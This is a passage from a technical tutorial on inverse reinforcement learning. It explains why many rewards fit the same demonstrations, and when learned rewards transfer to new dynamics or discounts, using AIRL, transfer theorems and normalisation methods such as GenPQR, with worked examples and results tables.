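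Cloning has the same d/n rate when a simple formula with d features describes the policy, so the theorem doesn't show that IRL is better at imitation either. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour advise using IRL when the reward is simple and the policy is hard to write down, and cloning in the opposite case.

The H in the bound matters for transfer because it weights an error in the reward by how much that error changes behaviour in the source environment. Converting the bound into one on the weights themselves means dividing by λ, which is tiny if some feature hardly affected the demonstrator's choices. For example, if a driver's demonstrations come from a nearly flat city, the learned weight on steep hills could be badly wrong without much effect on the bound, and the mistake would show only when the learner plans routes in a hilly city. If the source has no hills at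 all, λ is zero and no number of trips there is enough to estimate the weight, which is one reason to collect demonstrations in several environments.

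## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Demonstrations from a hilly city would supply the information about hills that demonstrations from a flat city lack. But in any single environment, some changes to the reward don't affect what the demonstrator does, so even unlimited demonstrations from that environment can't distinguish the true reward from these altered versions. This ambiguity is mostly harmless in the same environment, but under new dynamics it can make a learned reward no more useful than a cloned policy.

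### Changes that leave behaviour alone

The simplest change is to add a constant. Adding 5 to every reward in the two-state world raises every value by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the differences between actions stay the same. This works because the process never ends. When a process can end, adding a constant can change the best plan. For example, a driver who gets a reward of −1 for each minute on the road until reaching home does best to hurry, but adding 2 makes each minute worth +1, so the driver does best never to arrive.

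Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the behaviour of a demonstrator who always takes the best action. If that number is greater than one, a soft-optimal demonstrator would choose good actions more often, unless the temperature rose by the same factor.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

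r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path that starts in s₀, potential shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted return at the first step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second, and so on. Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the path's return changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every path from s₀, so the ranking of those paths stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

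Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 to every reward. For processes that can end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) requires the potential to be zero in final states. A driver paid extra for each minute on the road would then have to receive a matching payment on arrival, which restores the reason to go home.

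The same paper also introduced next-state redistribution, which moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. If pressing a button leads to A or B with equal chance, a reward of 1 either way has the same average as 2 for landing in A and 0 for landing in B, so a demonstrator who maximises the expected total treats them alike. Next-state redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that never happen. In the two-state world, pressing "stay" in A never leads to B, so the reward for that transition could be −100 without affecting the demonstrations. If someone then swaps the wiring, pressing "stay" in A always leads to B, and a learner with this reward will press the other button to stay in A.

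Even more rewards can explain the behaviour of a demonstrator who never errs. Pressing the wrong button could lower the reward by 0.9, 0.001 or 1,000, and the demonstrator would avoid it just the same. When a demonstrator makes occasional mistakes, we can infer from their frequency how much they lower the reward.

### What a soft-optimal policy does fix

Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the discount and the temperature, and the reward depends only on the state and action. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ then produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when, for some potential Φ,

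r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms are potential shaping terms, averaged over the next state. Kang credits the theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for dynamic discrete choice, and to Cao and co-authors (2021), who proved it for agents with an entropy bonus.

A shaped reward r₂ gives the same policy as the original reward r₁ because shaping shifts the soft values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the action probabilities depend only on differences between those values. If the soft values under r₁ are Q₁ and V₁, those under r₂ are Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) and V₁(s) − Φ(s). Substituting these into the Bellman equation for r₂ makes the potentials of the next state cancel, so the equation holds. The equation has only one solution, so these are the correct values.

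The other direction starts from the link between the policy and the soft advantage:

τ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

If r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, the left side of the equation is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the formula in the theorem, with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Two rewards that produce the same policy can therefore differ only through the values they give to states.

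The two-state world has four state-button pairs, so a reward that depends on state and action consists of four numbers. The demonstrator's behaviour determines only two numbers, the odds between the two buttons in A and the odds between them in B, so the potentials of the two states remain free. In general, behaviour leaves one free number per state, however many demonstrations there are.

If the reward may also depend on the next state, the soft-optimal policy determines it only up to both potential shaping and next-state redistribution. In the two-state world, the reward then consists of eight numbers, but behaviour still places only two constraints on them. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that exactly the same ambiguity remains for the demonstrator of Bayesian IRL, which errs at random but plans as if it will make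 no errors.

### Swapping the buttons

Suppose the potential of each state is its value V under the best policy, which is 9 for A and 10 for B. The shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s) is then the advantage, which is 0 for the correct button and −0.9 for the wrong one. Optimizing this reward in the source environment produces exactly the best policy.

If the two buttons swap effects, the learned reward still gives 0 for "go" in A, and no press anywhere earns more than 0. But "go" now leaves the agent where it is, so an agent that maximises the learned reward stays in A forever and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 9. A clone of the best policy from before the swap does the same.

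The failure comes from how the learner recorded the shaped reward. In the source, pressing "stay" in A and remaining in A are the same event, so the learner can attach the −0.9 to the button or to the transition. After the swap they are different events:

| State | Button | Leads to after the swap | Reward if attached to the button | Reward if attached to the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | B | −0.9 | 0 |
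| A | go | A | 0 | −0.9 |
| B | stay | A | 0 | −0.9 |
| B | go | B | −0.9 | 0 |

With the reward attached to the transition, an agent in A presses "stay", moves to B and remains there by pressing "go", as it should. Potential shaping written on (state, action, next state) leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, because the potentials cancel along every path, however likely that path is. Skalse and Abate also prove a converse in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards agree on every comparison between probability distributions over paths from the same start only if they differ by potential shaping and a positive scale factor.

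Shaping written on (state, action) contains an average over the source dynamics P. Under new dynamics P′, the potentials would cancel only if the average used P′. The learned reward is therefore off by

γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′).

In the swapped world, this error is −0.9 for the button that now leads to B and +0.9 for the one that now leads to A. Heading for B is really better by 0.9, but the error favours A by 1.8, so an agent using the learned reward heads for A. The error disappears when all the potentials are equal. Otherwise it can be arbitrarily large, because the demonstrator's behaviour puts no limit on the potentials.

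### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the matching reward is the temperature times the logarithm of the policy:

r_log(s, a) = τ log π(a | s).

To check that r_log reproduces the policy π, we can guess that the soft value of every state is zero. Then Q(s, a) = r_log(s, a), and the soft value is τ log Σ_b π(b | s) = τ log 1 = 0, which confirms the guess. The action probabilities are proportional to exp(r_log/τ), which is π itself. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that r_log is the true reward after shaping, with the demonstrator's soft value as the potential.

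The calculation used neither the dynamics nor the discount. Every next state is worth zero, so where an action leads doesn't affect the choice of an agent that optimises this reward at temperature τ, and the agent follows π in any environment with the same states and actions. In the two-state world at τ = 1, the reward is −0.34 for the demonstrator's usual button and −1.24 for the other. The first of the two IQ-Learn fits is this reward with 0.12 added to both values, which is why it did no better than a clone after the swap.

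Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of that probability. So if the reward can be any function of state and action, assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal rules out almost nothing, and an incompetent demonstrator satisfies the assumption as well as a skilled one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, entropy-regularised IRL is exactly equivalent to behavioural cloning when the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a class of policies, multiplied by the temperature. Running IRL over these rewards is the same as fitting the policies directly by maximum likelihood, with either finite or unlimited demonstrations. Kang shows that adversarial IRL can also learn the logarithm of a policy. If its policy comes to match the demonstrator's exactly, and its discriminator is flexible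 enough to be optimal, the learned score equals log π, where π is that policy. Separating a reward from that score takes further assumptions.

An IRL algorithm that can return any reward may therefore return the log-policy, and no demonstration from the source environment could be evidence against that choice. To learn a reward that does better than a cloned policy under new dynamics, the algorithm needs something besides those demonstrations to help it select a better reward.

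The log-policy is much more useful as a reward in the environment it came from. Starting in A, always pressing the right button earns −0.34 per step, or −3.4 in total, and always pressing the wrong one earns −12.4 in total, a difference of 9. Under the true reward the two policies earn 9 and 0, so the difference is the same. Both log-policy totals are lower than the true ones by 12.4, the demonstrator's soft value of A. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy preserves the difference in total reward between any two policies with the same starting state, provided that the dynamics and the discount are the demonstrator's own. A learner that optimises the log-policy in the source environment without an entropy bonus therefore finds the policy that is best under the true reward.

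The theorem applies only to comparisons between policies with the same distribution of starting states, so it can't be used to compare the starting states themselves. With the log-policy as the reward, the best policy is worth −3.4 from either A or B, although under the true reward B is worth 1 more than A.

Van der Laan and colleagues also apply the result to an agent that can no longer take some actions, such as a patient whose doctor can no longer prescribe a treatment. All rewards that fit the old behaviour predict the same new behaviour, as long as the remaining actions have the same effects as before.

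Even in the source environment, ambiguity can do harm if the demonstrator never errs. If the demonstrator always presses "stay" in B, the observer cannot tell whether "go" is worse or equally good. A reward of zero everywhere fits this behaviour, and a learner that optimises that reward may press anything. Skalse and Abate prove that the observed policy determines the full set of optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time.

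### Theorems on transfer

Skalse and Abate's general result on new dynamics applies to any demonstrator model that is unaffected by next-state redistribution. If the target dynamics differ from the source dynamics, there are two rewards that produce the same demonstrator behaviour in the source but have different optimal policies in the target. A reward learned from behaviour in the source is therefore not guaranteed to work in the target, though how much this matters depends on the premises.

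The learner sees the demonstrator's policy exactly, so collecting more data from the source does not help. It also has the right model of the demonstrator, and it returns some reward that would produce the policy. This is the most favourable case for the learner, and a wrong model can only make its task harder.

Redistributing reward among the possible next states without changing its average does not affect the behaviour of demonstrators who are optimal, soft-optimal or prone to the random errors assumed in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The same is true of any other demonstrator whose choices depend on the reward only through the values Q(s, a), because those values include only the average reward over next states. Changing the model of how people make mistakes is therefore unlikely to resolve the ambiguity about which reward explains their behaviour.

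The theorem applies even if the dynamics differ for only one action in one state, and by any amount. A stronger version shows that even a small change can do great damage. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies in the target the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Whatever behaviour the learner observes, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

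Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a square grid whose edges wrap around. In the source environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and the other directions work similarly. In the target environment the agent always moves in the direction it intends. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. A second reward gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. In the source, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. The target has no diagonal steps, so an agent maximising the first reward moves right, while one maximising the second moves left.

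The remaining important premise is that the reward may be any function of the state, action and next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and the theorem as stated no longer applies. But shaping averaged over next states is still possible, as the paper notes, so many rewards can still explain the same behaviour if the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

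In the two-state world, all the rewards on state and button that fit the demonstrator differ, apart from a constant, in only one number d, the potential of B minus the potential of A. The true reward has d = 0. Suppose that in the target, with probability p, each button does the opposite of what it did in the source. A learner that optimises one of these rewards then prefers the demonstrator's usual button by 0.9(1 − 2p + 2pd).

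| d | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | Heads for in the source | Heads for with 5% slips | Heads for after a full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −9 | 2 | 11 | B | A | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | B | B | A |

The reward with d = 1, which is the advantage plus a constant, fails after the full swap. The reward with d = −10 still works after the swap but fails when the buttons slip 5% of the time. A learner using it and starting in A then collects 0.45 when 8.55 was possible. With d = −1,000, a slip rate of 0.05% is enough to reverse the learner's choice. For any change in reliability, however small, some reward that fits the demonstrator perfectly leads to the wrong choice.

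Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for a change in the discount. Rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour can rank policies in opposite orders under the new discount, even if it is close to the old one. The theorem assumes that potential shaping under the old discount does not affect the demonstrator's behaviour, and that in at least one state the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. Without the second assumption, no action could trade a reward now for a reward later, so the discount would not matter.

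In their example, a traveller can reach a destination directly or through a stopover. Shaping adds 90 to the reward for travelling to the stopover and subtracts 100 from the reward for travelling on from there. At a discount of 0.9, the detour gains 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so behaviour stays the same. At 0.8, the detour gains 10. If the amounts are 900 and 1,000, it gains 10 at a discount of 0.89. With the signs reversed, the detour loses 10 in both cases. Unlike a change of dynamics, a change of discount can change behaviour even when the learner has recorded the shaping on transitions, because the potentials cancel only at the discount for which they were written.

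### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems rule out a guarantee of transfer, but many of the rewards that fit may still transfer. The true reward is one of them if the model of the demonstrator is right. In the two-state world, every reward with d between −9 and ½ gives the right policy both with 5% slips and after a full swap. An algorithm that happened to choose a small potential would do well in both cases. But the demonstrations can't determine that choice, so it has to come from the algorithm's design, prior knowledge or data collected elsewhere.

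Restricting the candidate rewards is one way to make that choice. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, and the theorem about the discount no longer applies. Skalse and Abate also consider cases where the true reward is only likely to be simple, or to be zero almost everywhere. If the algorithm searches for rewards of that kind, and the ones that fit the behaviour also agree in the target, the learned reward will probably transfer.

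A restriction gives a guarantee only if the true reward and the reward the algorithm returns both satisfy it, and if it excludes the harmful candidates. Restricting the reward to depend only on states and actions does not exclude them. A reward that depends on the state alone leaves fewer candidates, but whether this excludes all the harmful ones depends on the dynamics of the source environment.

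## Assuming the reward has a simple form

Many things people want are states of the world, such as being at home or having a warm room. If the true reward depends only on the state, the learner can consider only rewards of that kind. This rules out most shaped rewards, because shaping usually makes a reward depend on the action as well.

### What a state-only reward rules out

Two rewards that explain the same soft-optimal behaviour differ by γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. If both rewards depend on the state alone, this difference cannot vary with the action. In each state, every action must then lead to the same average potential:

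Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, b) Φ(s′), for all actions a and b.

In the two-state world, one button leads to A and the other to B, so the two potentials must be equal and the rewards differ only by a constant. The demonstrator's behaviour now shows that B is worth exactly 1 more than A. In general, Cao and co-authors show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials satisfy the condition above.

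Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two state-only rewards have the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. Their tasks can add a known reward to the person's own, such as a bonus for parking a car. Even doubling the person's reward can therefore change which policies are optimal, because a driver who cares twice as much about pedestrians will give up more of the bonus for their sake.

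Having few parameters is a different kind of simplicity, and it guarantees less on its own. Suppose a learner in the two-state world models the reward as a weighted sum of two features, "in B" and "pressed the demonstrator's usual button". Weights of 1 and 0 explain the behaviour perfectly. Weights of 0 and 0.9 do too, but they fail when the buttons are swapped. Using few features helps only if no combination of them is a shaping term.

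### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only assumption into an algorithm called AIRL. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. But the discriminator has a fixed form, with the learner's own policy π inside it:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

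Only f is learned. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but here that forces exp(f) to equal π(a | s). So f is the log-policy, which transfers no better than a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

To get a reward that can transfer, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

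The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h by logistic regression, so that D better separates the demonstrator's transitions from the policy's.
3. Give each transition the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy for this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

The −log π term in step 3 acts as an entropy bonus, so the policy in step 4 moves toward the soft-optimal policy for f. At the end, the user discards the policy and h and trains a new policy on g in the target environment.

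In the two-state world, f must equal −0.34 for the button that leads to B and −1.24 for the one that leads to A. If we set h to 0 in A, the only solution is h = 1 in B, with g = −1.24 in A and g = −0.24 in B. The reward term g is then the true reward minus 1.24, and the shaping term makes up the rest of f. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal the log-policy, with h = 0 everywhere.

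Two implementation details matter for transfer. A discriminator trained only against the latest policy can stop giving low reward to the behaviour of earlier, bad policies, which makes its reward hard to optimise from scratch. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed in samples from the previous 20 iterations. In the robot experiments, they also made g linear and h a small neural network, so those experiments tested the assumption that the reward is linear as well as state-only.

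### The theorem and its conditions

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" for a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of them. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Fu and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are decomposable, the true and learned rewards depend only on the state, and the learned reward explains the behaviour that the true reward produced, then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.

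With deterministic dynamics, all the states that an agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. Since the links connect all the states, the potential is constant.

Some simple worlds fail the condition. For example, suppose four rooms, North, East, South and West, surround a courtyard, and the agent has one button that moves it clockwise and one that moves it anticlockwise. North and South lead only to East and West, and East and West lead only to North and South, so the rooms form two groups with no link between them. If the true reward is 1 in East and 0 elsewhere, a potential of 1 in East and West gives another state-only reward that fits: 0.9 in North and South, 0 in East and −1 in West. If the anticlockwise button then breaks and leaves the agent where it is, an agent that starts in North with the learned reward stays there and collects a true reward of 0. Moving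 to East and staying there would have earned 9. The ambiguity would have disappeared if the agent had been able to stay put in the source environment. Fu and colleagues note that adding this option to every state is usually enough.

The theorem also needs deterministic dynamics, although this assumption is not part of its statement. If both buttons in the two-state world lead to A or B with equal probability, the states are linked, but the buttons have the same effect, so the demonstrator presses them at random whatever the reward. A reward of 100 in A therefore fits this behaviour as well as the true reward does. The error in the proof is to infer equal potentials from equal average potentials. Fu and colleagues do assume deterministic dynamics in a second theorem, which shows that g recovers the true reward and h the soft value function, each up to a constant.

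Random transitions also cause problems for the algorithm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that AIRL's h(s′) depends on the one next state that occurred, while the advantage depends on the average over all next states. The second theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and Gleave and Toyer warn that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching it. *f-IRL* (2020), a later method that matches how often agents visit each state, relies on the same theorems for its claim of disentangled rewards, so that claim has the same limits.

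Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it depends on state alone. This is too strong, because shaping defined on transitions leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. The counterexample in their proof uses a reward defined on actions.

### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

AIRL's best-known evidence is a pair of simulated transfer tasks. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. During the demonstrations it must go round a wall on the left, and in the target environment it must go round on the right. In the second, a four-legged robot called an ant learns to run forwards, and the target environment shrinks and disables two of its front legs. Fu and colleagues trained a new policy on each learned reward in the target. GAIL has no reward to retrain on, so they ran its policy there unchanged. The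 scores are averages over five runs, under the true reward:

| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, unchanged policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. On the ant it reached less than half the true reward's score, though the robot did learn a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling with its hind legs. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because only AIRL's policies were trained in the target. But the state-action version of AIRL was also trained there and did about as badly as GAIL, which is good evidence that the form of the reward made the difference. A state-only reward was not sufficient by itself, since a rival algorithm that compared whole trajectories failed both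 tasks with one, having already learned poorly in the source.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state worsens performance in the source environment. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. The loss was smaller on three other tasks. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports that state-only AIRL learned significantly worse policies than the state-action version.

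Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get good imitation and transfer from one configuration. AIRL learns only from fresh runs of its current policy, which takes a lot of interaction. Arnob replaced AIRL's policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that reuses stored transitions, and trained the policy directly on the state-only reward. The method imitated as well as or better than a strong adversarial baseline on four robot tasks. In the shifted maze, the retrained policy reached the goal, but results varied widely between runs. Starting episodes from varied states reduced this variation.

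Arnob's method failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the particular leg lengths may have favoured the original algorithm. But SAC trained on the true reward averaged 1,089 on the same disabled ant, so the body could run and SAC could train it to. The failure more likely came from the learned reward or the difficulty of optimising it.

### When actions matter in themselves

The goal in both tasks was to be somewhere or move somewhere, which suits a state-only reward. But some preferences are about the actions themselves. For example, a patient may dislike a treatment regardless of its result, and a driver may dislike braking hard.

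Suppose pressing "go" in the two-state world reduces the demonstrator's reward by 0.8. At temperature 1, the demonstrator then chooses the button that leads to B 62% of the time from A and 89% of the time from B. Every state-only reward predicts the same rate from both states, so none fits. A learner that uses the closest one will still rank B above A. After the buttons swap, it stays in B by pressing "go" repeatedly, which yields 0.2 per step and 2 in total. Pressing "stay" every time would alternate between the states without this penalty and yield 5.3.

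Here the bad fit is at least a sign that the state-only assumption may be wrong. Cao and co-authors give an exact test, a system of equations that has a solution if and only if some state-only reward explains the policy. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a demonstrator who enjoys pressing "go" in A and "stay" in B can behave exactly like one who wants to be in B.

### A defence from random matrices

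Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL against the objection that its condition on the dynamics is unrealistic. They replace decomposability with a condition on one matrix. Let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator chooses the actions, and let n be the number of states. They claim that, as the discount approaches 1, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if

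rank(P − I) = n − 1,

which means that constant vectors are the only ones that P − I sends to zero.

An observer usually doesn't know P, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, with every possible row of probabilities equally likely. They prove that in large environments, one singular value of P − I is zero and the others are close to 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability and by a wide margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave consistent results.

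The random-matrix result may well be right, but the rank condition is not enough to identify the reward. The courtyard meets the condition, since a demonstrator who sometimes walks each way gives P − I a rank of 3, yet two quite different state-only rewards fit there. The world whose buttons work at random also meets it. The change φ(s) in a state-only reward must equal γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every action, and Φ is constrained only because this expression must have the same value for every action. Early in the proof, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly average the equation over actions, which removes that constraint. This leaves φ = (γP − I)Φ, and because φ is unknown, any potential satisfies the equation for some φ. Their theorem also starts by taking γP − I to have rank n − 1, but that matrix has full rank for any discount below 1.

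Their conclusion can still hold in the random environments they describe. If each action has its own random transition matrix, then with probability one the difference between two such matrices maps only constant potentials to zero. This fits an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which AIRL recovered the true reward, up to a constant, in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. But the margin is no longer wide. With 900 states, the largest singular value of the difference is only about 0.09, because every action scatters the agent almost evenly over all the states. Since the demonstrator has so little control, its behavior reveals the reward very slowly.

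Real environments also differ from these. In a maze, for example, almost every entry of P is zero because an agent can only move to nearby places. Zhang and colleagues extend their result to environments with obstacles, but only when the obstacles affect a small number of states, and they name this restriction as a limitation to work on.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They recovered rewards with AIRL using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh runs, and then trained the new policy with SAC. Over five transfers, three between mazes and two between ant bodies, including the disabled ant, they report scores close to those of SAC on the true reward. Using SAC in the source gave poor results, which could explain Arnob's failure. Zhang and colleagues blame the variance of importance weights, which correct for old data, but the SAC updates that Arnob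 writes out contain no such weights, so the reason for the poor results is less clear.

### Few changes or few features

A reward can also be simple in the sense that it rarely changes over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks of fixed length in which the reward may change at every step. Allowing these changes makes the reward more ambiguous, because each state has a free potential at each step. Among the rewards that reproduce the policy, they look for one that changes the fewest times or, alternatively, one that combines as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. Both methods require the environment's dynamics.

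To minimise the number of times the reward changes, their algorithm finds the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, then the longest stretch before that, and so on back to the start. They prove that this finds the minimum in polynomial time. To minimise the number of features, they put the rewards for all steps side by side in a matrix and minimise its rank. Minimising rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

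Even a reward that depends on actions can be identified if it stays the same over consecutive time steps. On the last step, the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward, and one step earlier it also considers where the action leads. If the reward is the same on both steps, comparing the two policies separates the immediate reward from the value of the next state. This determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the dynamics meet the condition for state-only rewards.

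If the assumption is false, the same comparison misleads. Suppose the two-state world lasts two steps. A demonstrator who always gets a reward of 1 in B heads there 71% of the time on the first step and presses a button at random on the last. Another demonstrator, who values pressing the usual button at 0.9 on the first step and has no preference on the last, behaves identically. The algorithm chooses the first explanation because its reward doesn't change between steps. If the second is true and the buttons swap effects, the demonstrator will still press the usual button 71% of the time on the first step, as a clone would, but the learner will press it 29% of the time.

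Limited data tends to make the estimated reward too simple. Shehab and colleagues tested the fewest-changes method on a five-by-five grid where the reward changed five times over 50 steps. The method found all five changes from 8 million trajectories, but an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. Few applications outside simulation will have 8 million demonstrations, even for an environment this small.

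They also tested transfer from the open grid to one with blocked paths and one with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. The true reward combined two features, a home square and a water square, whose weights drifted over time. Every method received the exact policy from the open grid. The scores are log-likelihoods of the behaviour that is optimal for the true reward in the new grid, so higher is better:

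| Policy in the new grid | Blocked paths | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the fewest-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Unchanged policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a reward with randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a constant maximum-entropy reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with the fewest features transferred best, and the assumption behind it was true. The constant reward came from a learner that knew the true features but falsely assumed that their weights never changed. In both grids, using the constant reward did worse than keeping the old policy unchanged.

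## Fixing the reward by a convention

Economists often let the reward take any form but fix part of it in advance, for example by setting the reward for "do nothing" to zero in every state. This convention, called a normalisation, picks one reward from all those that fit the observed behaviour. It does so even when the convention is false, so it matters which conclusions depend on it.

### One equation per state

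The behaviour of a soft-optimal demonstrator leaves one free number per state, the potential, so one equation per state is enough to pick a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses equations of the form

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), for every state s.

Here the analyst supplies both the reference policy μ and g(s), the average reward under μ in state s. If μ always takes the same action, called the anchor action, the equation fixes that action's reward. In Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor's reward is zero. The anchor can also differ between states. If μ chooses uniformly at random and g is zero, the rewards in each state average to zero across actions.

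A one-step decision shows the effect of the convention. A demonstrator with temperature 1 takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The difference between their rewards is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4, or about 1.39. If the rarer action is the anchor, with its reward set to 0, the more common action has a reward of log 4. If the more common action is the anchor, the rarer one has a reward of −log 4. If the rewards must average zero, the more common action has a reward of about 0.69 and the rarer one about −0.69.

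In a one-step problem, these conventions are interchangeable because switching between them shifts both rewards equally. In a multi-step problem, they may not be, because the shift can differ between states and the agent's actions affect which state comes next.

### Recovery by classification and regression

The log-policy already fits the behaviour, so the only remaining task is to find the potential that makes it satisfy the convention. The paper's algorithm, GenPQR, does this with ordinary supervised learning:

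1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Call the logarithm of its predicted probability u(s, a).
2. Start with Q = 0. For each recorded transition from s to s′, compute u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b). Fit a regression that predicts this number from s and a, and use the fitted function as the new Q. Repeat until Q settles.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

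The regressions solve a linear Bellman equation. The equation contains no maximum because Q is the value of following the fixed policy μ, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for a best policy. Averaging the formula in step 3 over μ gives g(s), as the convention requires. With exact inputs, the result is the only reward that both fits the behaviour and satisfies the convention.

In the one-step case the discount is zero, so a single regression gives Q = u, which is −0.22 for the common action and −1.61 for the anchor. Subtracting the anchor's value from both gives log 4 for the common action and 0 for the anchor.

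The classifier in step 1 is a behavioural clone, so anything the reward adds to the clone comes from the recorded transitions and the convention.

Rare actions cause difficulty in practice because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate. An anchor that appears 5 times per 1,000 decisions on average will often appear 3 or 8 times in a sample of that size, which shifts the estimated rewards of the other actions by about 0.5 in the one-step case. The paper's error bound accordingly grows as the demonstrator's rarest action becomes rarer, and as the reference policy relies more on actions the demonstrator seldom takes.

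GenPQR generalises Deep PQR, which Geng and co-authors introduced in 2020. (PQR stands for policy, Q and reward.) Deep PQR needs a fixed anchor with a known reward. It learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the demonstrator took the anchor, and needs a further regression to get the other rewards. GenPQR learns from every transition. The 2025 paper compared them in Deep PQR's own simulated environment, starting both from the same estimated policy. These are the mean squared errors of the recovered rewards over 100 runs:

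| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | Deep PQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The gap between Deep PQR's error and GenPQR's is small when anchor actions are plentiful. When the number of possible actions rose from 5 to 40, the number of anchor transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800, and Deep PQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor's true reward was zero throughout, so these experiments compare how well the methods estimate a reward when the convention is true.

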